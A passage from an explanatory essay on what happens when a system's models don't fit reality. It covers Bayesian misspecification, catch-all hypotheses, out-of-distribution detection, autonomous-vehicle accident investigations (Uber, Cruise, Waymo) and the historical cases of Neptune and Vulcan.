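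(0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰) / (0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰) ≈ 800,000 to 1

The walker model fits the observations far worse, so the system is practically certain that the generator is an animal. Another 100 seconds of similar observations would square the odds in favor of an animal.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens to belief in such cases as the data accumulate. Later work describes the result in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a model is from the truth:

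D = Σ P_true(o) × ln( P_true(o) / P_model(o) )

The sum runs over the possible observations. D from the generator is 0.09 for the animal model, 0.22 for the vehicle model and 0.51 for the walker model. Belief concentrates on the available model with the smallest D, however large that D is. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves this for a much wider range of models. Berk also showed that belief need not settle on one model. If the only available models had been a 30% model and a 70% model, both would have been equally close to the generator, and either could have held more belief for long stretches by chance.

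When a system chooses what to observe, the closest model also depends on its choices. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect their data. For instance, a patrol robot that listens only at night may settle on whichever wrong model best fits what it hears then. High confidence can be misplaced even when the list of models includes the true one. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that a wrong prior can frequently give false hypotheses high posterior probabilities.

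Jewson reviews several ways to limit the damage. One raises each likelihood to a power w below 1, so that every observation counts for less. With w = 0.1, the odds of 800,000 to 1 shrink to about 4 to 1, which reflects what the system knows far better. But after 1,000 seconds the odds are back at 800,000 to 1, so the method only delays false certainty. Other methods stop a few extreme readings from dominating the result. These help if the readings are glitches, but Jewson notes that outliers can equally come from something the model leaves out, and a system that routinely ignores them may miss the first signs of something new.

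*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes three situations distinguished by the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list of candidate models, although nobody knows which one it is. In an M-complete problem, the true model is not on the list, and researchers can conceive of it but can't use it, perhaps because it is too complex. In an M-open problem, they know that the true model is not on the list and can't write it down. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) reports that authors don't fully agree on how to separate M-complete from M-open. For a machine, the most important distinction is whether the true model is on the list, and *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) observes that readily available software for averaging models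 typically assumes that it is. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls both M-closed and M-complete a simplification of reality.

Stacking is a method for M-open problems. It chooses the mixture of models that best predicts data left out of the fitting, without trying to identify a true model. For the generator, a mixture of 60% animal and 40% vehicle predicts hard shaking in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50% of seconds, which is correct. Ordinary Bayesian averaging puts nearly all its weight on the animal and predicts 30%. But the mixture doesn't describe any real source, and an operator would be wrong to read it as a 60% chance of an animal. Stacking can improve the fit without improving the system's understanding of the source.

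### A hypothesis for everything else

A more direct response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that the true cause is not on the list. Without one, every unlisted cause has a probability of zero, and Bayes's rule can never raise it because the rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The statistician Dennis Lindley's "Cromwell's rule" allows a probability of zero only for logical falsehoods and a probability of one only for logical truths. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed the catch-all in 1970 to help scientists keep an open mind.

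Suppose the sensor system gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among the vehicle, the animal and the walker. It also needs a likelihood for the catch-all, meaning the probability of a 17-hertz reading if the source is none of these three. The table shows the results for two values of this likelihood.

| | No catch-all | Catch-all likelihood 0.005 | Catch-all likelihood 0.05 |
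|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 90% | 79% | 38% |
| Animal | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Walker | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Something else | not considered | 12% | 58% |

If the likelihood is 0.05, the hypothesis that the source is unknown rises from 1% to become the most probable explanation, as one would hope after a reading that no listed model predicted. If the likelihood is 0.005, the system still reports a vehicle. Two engineers with no data on unknown sources could arrive at these different values through assumptions that neither can justify. One might assume that unknown sources are equally likely to vibrate at any whole-number frequency from 1 to 20 hertz, which gives each frequency a probability of 0.05. The other might assume a range of 1 to 200 hertz, which gives each a probability of 0.005.

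Writing τ for the catch-all's prior and x for its likelihood, its posterior is

τx / ( τx + (1 − τ) × 0.00037 )

With τ at 0.01, this can range from 0 to 96% depending on x, and passes 50% when x is about 0.037. The prior is just as open to dispute. In a discussion reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), Lindley suggests keeping a small probability ε for other hypotheses. The statistician George Barnard replies that ε "may be anything up to 1", and that calling it ε only makes it sound small.

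Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, considers the same difficulty for scientific theories. One would have to know which theories scientists will think of later to say how probable some evidence is if every known theory is false. Salmon therefore compares only the theories that people have. Wenmackers and Romeijn, following Shimony, also assign no numerical probability to the catch-all. One version of their method leaves τ and x as unknowns, and the other makes every probability conditional on the true hypothesis being on the list. Both versions preserve comparisons between listed hypotheses. For example, a vehicle is ten times as probable as an animal in all three columns of the table.

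Knowing which model is likelier is enough for scientists, who can wait. A machine beside the track may have to decide whether to open a gate, and for that it needs to know more than that a vehicle is likelier than an animal. It can at least check whether its decision would change over a reasonable range of x. If so, it should look again or ask a person.

Designers can sometimes give the catch-all more content. For each piece of evidence that the listed physics theories could explain, *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) adds a hypothesis that some other, unspecified theory explains it. In medicine, the catch-all can be a disease that nobody has identified yet. When researchers discover one, they make it a hypothesis of its own and the catch-all shrinks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes. The philosopher John Earman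 (1992) compared the catch-all to a well from which new theories draw their probability, but worried that later theories would draw less and less. Deciding how to divide the catch-all is part of building a new model. A system can detect that it needs a new model without a likelihood for the unknown, by checking observations against its existing models' predictions.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

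A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data the fitted model would produce. The analyst chooses a summary of the data, such as a count, calculates or simulates how it would vary if the model were true, and sees where the real value falls.

After 100 seconds of the generator, the fitted system gives the animal model a posterior probability close to 1. That model predicts about 30 seconds of hard shaking, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, but the sensor counted 50. The probability of 50 or more under the animal model is about 1 in 45,000. The same observations that produce the high posterior therefore fit the animal model very poorly, and an engineer who looked only at the posterior would miss this.

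A single reading gives weaker evidence. To check the 17-hertz reading against the vehicle model, the system should add up the probabilities of all readings at least as improbable as that one. If the total is 2%, a real vehicle would produce a reading this improbable about once in 50 times. A system that took a reading every minute and raised an alarm at 2% would give a false alarm about once an hour.

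The result of a check also depends heavily on which summary of the data it uses. Suppose an engineer fits the model's rate of hard shaking to the data and gets 50%. The model then predicts 50 seconds of hard shaking in 100, but the engineer can't test it against the observed count, because that count was already used to set the rate. If the generator pulses regularly, though, hard and quiet seconds alternate, and the record switches between them 99 times in 100 seconds. A model in which each second is independent predicts about 50 switches, with a standard deviation of about 5, so an engineer who thinks to count the switches will see that the model is wrong.

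No single summary can detect every difference from ordinary data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), extending earlier work, shows that if different observations can share the same value of a summary, several different sources can produce exactly the same distribution of values. A test using only that summary will flag those sources no more often than it flags ordinary data. Using several summaries reduces the problem, but the analyst still has to guess which differences will matter.

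### Watching for a change

A system in continuous use needs a test it can run as the data arrive. In a cumulative-sum test, the engineer picks an alternative to the current model, and the system adds up the evidence for it, resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative. Suppose an animal was grazing near the sensor and the generator then replaced it. The current model, the animal, predicts hard shaking in 30% of seconds, and the engineer has chosen 50% as the alternative. Each second of hard shaking adds ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, and each quiet second subtracts 0.34. The total tends to fall while the animal is there, then rises by about 0.09 a second on average once the generator starts.

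If the alarm goes off at a total of 10, it takes about two minutes to detect the generator, and false alarms are on average at least six hours apart. A lower threshold would give a faster warning but more false alarms. The test is poor at detecting changes that don't resemble the alternative. If a cat replaced the grazing animal and shook the ground in only 5% of seconds, this test would never detect the change, and the engineer would need to run a second test for decreases.

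An alarm shows that the data have changed, but may not show why. If extreme readings become more common, the familiar sources may have drifted, as when frost hardens the ground and animals shake it more. Or the familiar sources may be unchanged, and some readings may come from a new source that resembles their extremes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that detectors that adjust themselves using unlabelled data cannot always distinguish these explanations. The paper constructs one case of each that produce identical unlabelled data, so no procedure can tell them apart from those data alone.

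A system that can't tell whether its familiar sources have drifted can miss most of the readings from a new one. Suppose that the designers allow the system to flag 5% of familiar readings by mistake, and that a tenth of all readings come from the new source. A threshold that keeps to the 5% limit if the familiar sources have drifted will catch only 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 34%, of the new readings if the familiar sources haven't drifted. A better calculation on the same data can't improve both cases, so someone has to check what is making some of the vibrations.

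### Unfamiliar inputs to neural networks

Neural networks that classify images have the same problem as the sensor with three models. A typical classifier turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100% over the classes it was trained on. If those classes are only cats and dogs, it divides the 100% between them even when the picture shows an aeroplane. Researchers have therefore built many detectors to flag "out of distribution" inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

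Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the most popular detectors can't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Some flag an input when the classifier is unsure of its label. But a classifier may be unsure about a familiar kind of photograph because it contains several objects, and one trained to tell dogs from cats may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have the features it relies on. Li and colleagues tested detectors of this type on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. They did worse with a text classifier that was about 96% accurate on familiar pairs of sentences, missing over 90% of the pairs from two other collections.

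Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training examples, using the features that the network computes just before its final answer. These features may not capture what distinguishes a new kind of input from the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and no measure of distance could supply them.

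The usual remedies did not fully solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian methods and ensembles flag an input when several plausible versions of a network give different predictions for it, but they get worse at detection as the familiar training data grow, because the predictions become more alike. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers improved detection on most tests but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Detection improved only slowly as networks got larger. Even after very large-scale pretraining, one network's features overlapped between familiar and unfamiliar images, so any detector using those features would have an error of over 5%.

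They also tested a network trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a catch-all class of "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the catch-all's examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the catch-all, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice. As with the two engineers, the catch-all's likelihood rested on an assumption about what unknown things are like, this time set by training. The assumption worked only for things like cups and skyscrapers.

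A model trained only on familiar inputs can flag improbable values, but it cannot show whether they came from an unfamiliar source. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Suppose that familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Values of 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, so a detector that uses only that curve has to treat them alike. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. Posterior predictive checks can also show that a value is odd without showing that it came from something new.

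Li and colleagues recommend deciding whether a system should flag a difference or handle it. A hospital usually wants its software to read scans from a new machine correctly, so a detector that rejects them all would be useless. Pretraining on many classes generally helps a system detect new kinds of object, and an "anything else" class can work if the designers know roughly what to expect.

Their results are hard to reconcile with the good scores many detectors achieve on standard tests, but mathematical work suggests an explanation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a system that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. They proved that no method works for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources, because inputs from the two can overlap. Learning can fail even when they don't overlap.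 But they concluded that detection is possible under certain conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the system can collect any number of familiar examples before stopping, no method succeeds in every case. They also found methods that work under stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every possible familiar one, the system can safely accept anything within that distance of an example it has seen and flag the rest. As it collects more examples, it flags fewer familiar inputs by mistake. Assuming that the frequency of inputs varies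 smoothly can also be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because the standard test sets happen to have properties like these.

Someone deploying a detector therefore needs a reason to believe that the same is true where it will operate. For the vibration sensor, that could mean guaranteeing that nothing unfamiliar vibrates within 3 hertz of any vehicle, animal or walker. A generator running at the same frequency as a truck would break the guarantee, and recording more trucks would not reveal the problem.

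## How systems fail when no available model fits

A machine whose models don't cover its situation often keeps producing answers as if they did. Accident records show four patterns. The machine forces an observation into the nearest category it has, switches back and forth between categories, responds correctly to a wrong account of events, or stops and waits. Each pattern leaves a sign an engineer can look for. In these cases, the missing piece was mostly something the designers already knew how to add, which bears on Kott and Alberts' suggestion that machines will fail when they need a drastically new model.

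### Sunlight taken for missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its satellites, which watched the American missile fields for the glow of rocket exhaust, had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The public account comes mainly from interviews that Petrov and a retired commander gave years later, so its details are less certain than those of the cases below, which have official records.

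The system misclassified a bright patch in the wrong place as a launch, much as the vibration sensor attributed a generator's vibrations to an animal. Petrov recalled that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Language models sometimes make a similar error when they treat an unfamiliar puzzle game as a familiar one.

You can tell that an observation has been forced into a category when the other things the category predicts are missing. Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. Ground radars, which should have detected the missiles once they rose above the horizon, showed nothing. A machine can make the same check if its model of a launch includes what other sensors should detect.

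Existing concepts were enough to explain the alarm. The designers knew that reflected sunlight could confuse the satellites and had chosen orbits that viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, partly to avoid this problem. They had not allowed for this alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Soviet engineers reportedly responded by checking warnings against a satellite in a different orbit, which would be unlikely to catch the same reflection.

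### One pedestrian, several labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the label and predicted path that the software assigned to her at each moment.

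| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
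| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of things with its label. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the past positions and treated the woman as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect some positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It never predicted that she was walking across the road. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers 7 metres in five seconds, so a program that kept her positions and ignored the labels could have predicted her path.

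The label "other" was a catch-all hypothesis of the kind discussed in the last section. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and relied on the bad assumption that they would stay where they were.

If the label a self-driving car assigns to an object keeps changing while the object moves smoothly, the car may have no model that fits it. An engineer could program the car to count those changes and slow down as they accumulate, even if it can't identify the object.

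The labels explain why the software failed to predict the collision, but only partly why she died. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

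By the definition used here, the software needed a new model. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and adjusting its parameters would not have added that goal. It could extrapolate a pedestrian's path from her speed only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian, and it never did. Jaywalking was not new to the designers, however. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

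After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians, keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and remove the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the accident, a later version of the software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This test was easy to pass because the engineers already knew which accident they had to prevent.

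### The right response to the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for some 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

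Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the taxi would often pull out of traffic, but in other cases would stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. That night the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, which was a terrible response to the actual collision.

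The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes the engineering analysis of this error. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

The robotaxi had much better information a few seconds earlier. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the investigation reports. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. Its camera recorded the Nissan striking her, and soon afterwards it stopped tracking her reliably.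 Braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her. Koopman says it behaved as though it had forgotten that a pedestrian was nearby.

When a system acts on a wrong story, the sign of the mistake is a result the story doesn't predict. A car pulling over after a side impact should roll freely, but the woman's leg made one of this car's wheels turn at a different speed from the others. The software attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. This second mistake limited the harm from the first, because the car could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

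The system could already stay still, which was the response it needed. Cruise updated the collision software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary. It recalled 950 vehicles after California suspended its permits. A more general fix would be a rule that a person who disappears from view beside the car is probably still there. That idea isn't new either, since infants learn it about hidden objects.

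Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote operator after any detected collision, a rule that doesn't require the car to diagnose the collision correctly. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Some Cruise employees dismissed the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The waiting rule supports this view, because Cruise could have adopted it without imagining this particular accident.

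### Traffic lights without power

Developers generally program automated vehicles to stop and ask for help when they are unsure, Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). This can cause problems when hundreds of vehicles do it at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had already programmed its cars to treat a junction with unpowered traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice, and the power cut produced so many requests that a backlog formed while cars waited in the road.

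*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, using Waymo's figures and emergency services' records. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The cars resumed driving by themselves after 96% of these stops. But a disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

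Bystanders can easily see when cars halt, but a more useful sign for the company is a sudden rise in the same request from many cars, because it suggests a common cause. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That may be enough when cars need help at different times. But if all 829 cars had requested help at once and each request took a minute to answer, the 70 operators would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities.

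Each car had a suitable model of a dark junction but lacked a model of the power cut, which would have connected one dark junction with the next. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing the robotaxis that were blocking one another could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and told the city that it had changed its staffing and emergency procedures. This was like adding a window to the model of the cold room, since the engineers already knew what a power cut was. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

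### A wrong answer from a person

Asking a person for help works only if the person answers correctly. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

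The car again responded correctly to a wrong description of the situation, but this time a person supplied the description. The car already had the right category available, had stopped, and had sent the right question. A possible safeguard is to ask a second person whenever an answer would make the car abandon a precaution that its own observations support.

Waymo had already recalled its cars for a software update in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another pass on 25 March. The preliminary findings don't establish why the worker gave the wrong answer, or whether the earlier passes had the same cause.

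### Red spades and black hearts

People also force observations into familiar categories. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed 28 students playing cards, some ordinary and some in the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. They showed each card for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer and longer, up to one second, until the student identified it correctly.

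On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to identify an ordinary card and 114 to identify a trick card. They had identified every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but they still could not identify about a tenth of the trick cards at a full second.

The most common error was to see a normal card. A student shown a black three of hearts might confidently report an ordinary three of hearts or a three of spades. All but one of the students made this error at least once. Some saw a compromise between the colours, such as purple for a red six of spades. Some became confused and could not settle on a suit or a colour, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. These responses resemble the false missile warning and the changing labels in Tempe, although a similar error doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

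Recognising a red spade requires no new concept, since the card combines a familiar shape with a familiar colour. The students had to give up only the rule that spades are black. Once they had encountered a trick card, they identified later ones much faster. Uber's software, by contrast, improved only after engineers rewrote it. The comparison slightly favours people, because the students saw the same card repeatedly, with no penalty for a wrong answer, while a driver may have only one chance.

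### Keeping, questioning or replacing a frame

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, has a theory of what they do with such surprises. *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (Klein and colleagues, 2007) uses the word "frame" for a story, map, script or plan that connects observations. A few striking clues suggest a frame. The frame then guides what the person looks for and counts as relevant, and what they find may change the frame.

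When an observation doesn't fit a person's frame, they can keep the frame by explaining the observation away, perhaps as a faulty reading. They can question the frame by checking the evidence and asking what else the frame predicts. They can also compare it with a rival frame, or replace it and reinterpret the earlier observations. Keeping the frame is often right, because many odd readings are faulty. It becomes a mistake when a person explains away one anomaly after another without considering them together.

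According to Klein, experts and beginners reason in much the same way, but experts have richer frames. Their expectations are more exact, so they notice sooner when something is missing. Petrov's doubts fit this description. He had a definite idea of what an American attack would look like, and he also had a rival frame, in which a system he knew to be new and unreliable had malfunctioned. He later said he had not been certain, and we remember his judgement partly because it was right.

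Training doesn't guarantee this flexibility. The researcher Jenny Rudolph put trainee anaesthetists in a simulated emergency in which the patient's breathing tube was blocked. Some stuck to one diagnosis despite the evidence against it, some jumped between diagnoses without testing any properly, and a few stalled. Those who did well committed to a diagnosis, tested it, and dropped it when it failed.

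A machine could follow the same procedure if it stored its failed expectations instead of dealing with each one separately. Cruise's taxi had a record of a pedestrian struck by a car, a pedestrian who disappeared, an impact, and a wheel that did not turn normally. Each had an innocent explanation, but together they strongly suggested a person under the car.

### The limits of arguing from accidents

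These cases show that the four patterns occur, but not how often, because investigators write reports about collisions and not about the ordinary drives that the same software handled. The investigation report filed by Cruise (2024) describes the San Francisco accident as the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in more than five million miles. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. A system that fails badly in strange situations can still be safer overall than human drivers. KQED reports that Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco.

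The warning signs have the same problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that labels keep changing in 90% of dangerous misreadings and in 1% of harmless encounters, and that one encounter in 100,000 is a dangerous misreading. There would be about 1,100 false alarms for every real one. A car could reasonably ease off the accelerator at every alarm, but it could not reasonably make an emergency stop each time. Uber had a real problem with false alarms, but suppressing the brakes was a bad solution. To choose a response, engineers need to know how often each sign appears on ordinary drives, which accident reports rarely include.

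Similar accidents can also have different causes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block, as the woman in Tempe had been. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is preliminary. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the car misread the child, because even a car with a perfect model needs distance to stop.

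Evidence about a failure may come from people with a stake in how it is described. For example, Cruise commissioned the reports on its own accident, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible.

Machines may need drastically new models more often than it appears, for two reasons. Companies run these cars on mapped streets within approved areas, where they meet fewer truly unfamiliar situations. And once investigators have explained an accident, the missing category usually looks obvious. An engineer who had only the Tempe software's changing labels would have had to work out whether the fault lay in the sensors, the classifier or the list of goals before concluding that the software needed a rule for jaywalkers.

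## Deciding whether to repair a model or replace it

When a model fails, someone still has to decide how much of it to change. A repair keeps the model's central rules and alters something around them, such as a number, a sensor setting or the list of objects present. A replacement changes the central rules. Choosing between them can be hard. In the nineteenth century, one astronomer proposed the same kind of repair for similar problems with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, but it was right only for Uranus.

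### Uranus and the missing planet

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it 17 times, as far back as 1690, but had taken it for a star, so astronomers soon had more than a century of positions. They couldn't fit one orbit to all of them. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how an orbit that matched the observations since 1781 missed the older ones, and vice versa. The error grew towards 1800, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830, and by the 1840s was larger than ever.

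Astronomers considered at least six explanations. Alexis Bouvard, who had computed the tables for Uranus, blamed the old observations, but new ones soon disagreed with the tables too. A comet might have struck the planet around 1781, but one blow wouldn't explain an orbit that kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a resisting medium in space matched the whole record. That left an unseen planet or a law of gravity that was different that far from the Sun.

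Some prominent astronomers considered a different law of gravity. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was open to it, according to *John Couch Adams* (2020). Friedrich Bessel suggested that Saturn might attract Uranus as if it had one mass and attract the Sun as if it had another. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) recounts how he tested Newton's law with specially built pendulums. The results went against his idea, and he came to favor an outer planet as the explanation.

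Urbain Le Verrier wrote in 1846 that astronomers should alter the law of gravitation only as a last resort, because earlier attempts to blame it had always failed under closer study. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) follows his work step by step. He recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, which reduced the error without removing it. He reworked the old observations himself and added 262 newer ones. He assumed a new planet only after these steps, placing it about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, and calculated the orbit and mass that would cause the remaining errors. With this planet included, the errors fell to a few arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) for old and new observations alike.

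Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, 52 arcminutes (just under a degree) from the predicted place. The rest of the prediction was much less accurate. Le Verrier had put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36.2 times the Earth's and ruled out anything below 35, but it is about 30. He had also estimated its mass at about twice the true value. The repair was still right that a planet was missing from the model, and its predicted position was close enough for Galle to find it.

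Airy had found a way to test the idea of a new planet before anyone searched for it. He had measured errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun as well as in its direction, and he asked whether the proposed planet explained the distance errors too. Le Verrier answered at once, but John Couch Adams, who had made similar calculations in Cambridge, did not reply. Adams's predictions for the planet's position also ranged over more than 20 degrees.

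### Mercury and the planet that wasn't there

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves forward. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) reproduces a twentieth-century account of the causes.

| Source of the advance | Arcseconds a century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis, which shifts the measurements | 5,025.6 |
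| Pull of the other planets | 531.5 |
| Slight flattening of the Sun | 0.01 |
| Total from these causes | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6 ± 0.9 |

In 1848, when Mercury's motion did not fit his earlier theory, Le Verrier wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the fault lay in the calculations or in astronomers' knowledge of the heavens. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) describes his more rigorous later work, which used 397 observations from Paris and 14 transits of Mercury across the Sun. He reported the anomaly in 1859 as an unexplained advance of 38 arcseconds a century, and Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882.

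Even that number depended on a choice about how to interpret Mercury's passages across the Sun, which could have pointed partly to an error in the assumed shape of its orbit. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) explains that Le Verrier neglected this possibility and used the Paris observations to justify doing so.

Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a belt of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him in person and, in January 1860, announced the planet Vulcan. He predicted further crossings, and when they didn't happen, he adjusted the orbit and predicted others. Two experienced observers reported seeing Vulcan during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave for it disagreed. Photographic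 searches at the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 found nothing.

Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's motion could be explained if the force fell with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Berche and Medina note that the same exponent gave wrong results for other planets. Under Hall's law every planet's perihelion advances by the same angle in each orbit, about a tenth of an arcsecond. This would give the Earth an extra 10 arcseconds a century, compared with about 4 under general relativity.

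Albert Einstein's theory, which he completed in 1915, changed the account of gravity altogether. For a planet's extra advance it gives

advance per orbit = 6πGM / ( c² a (1 − e²) )

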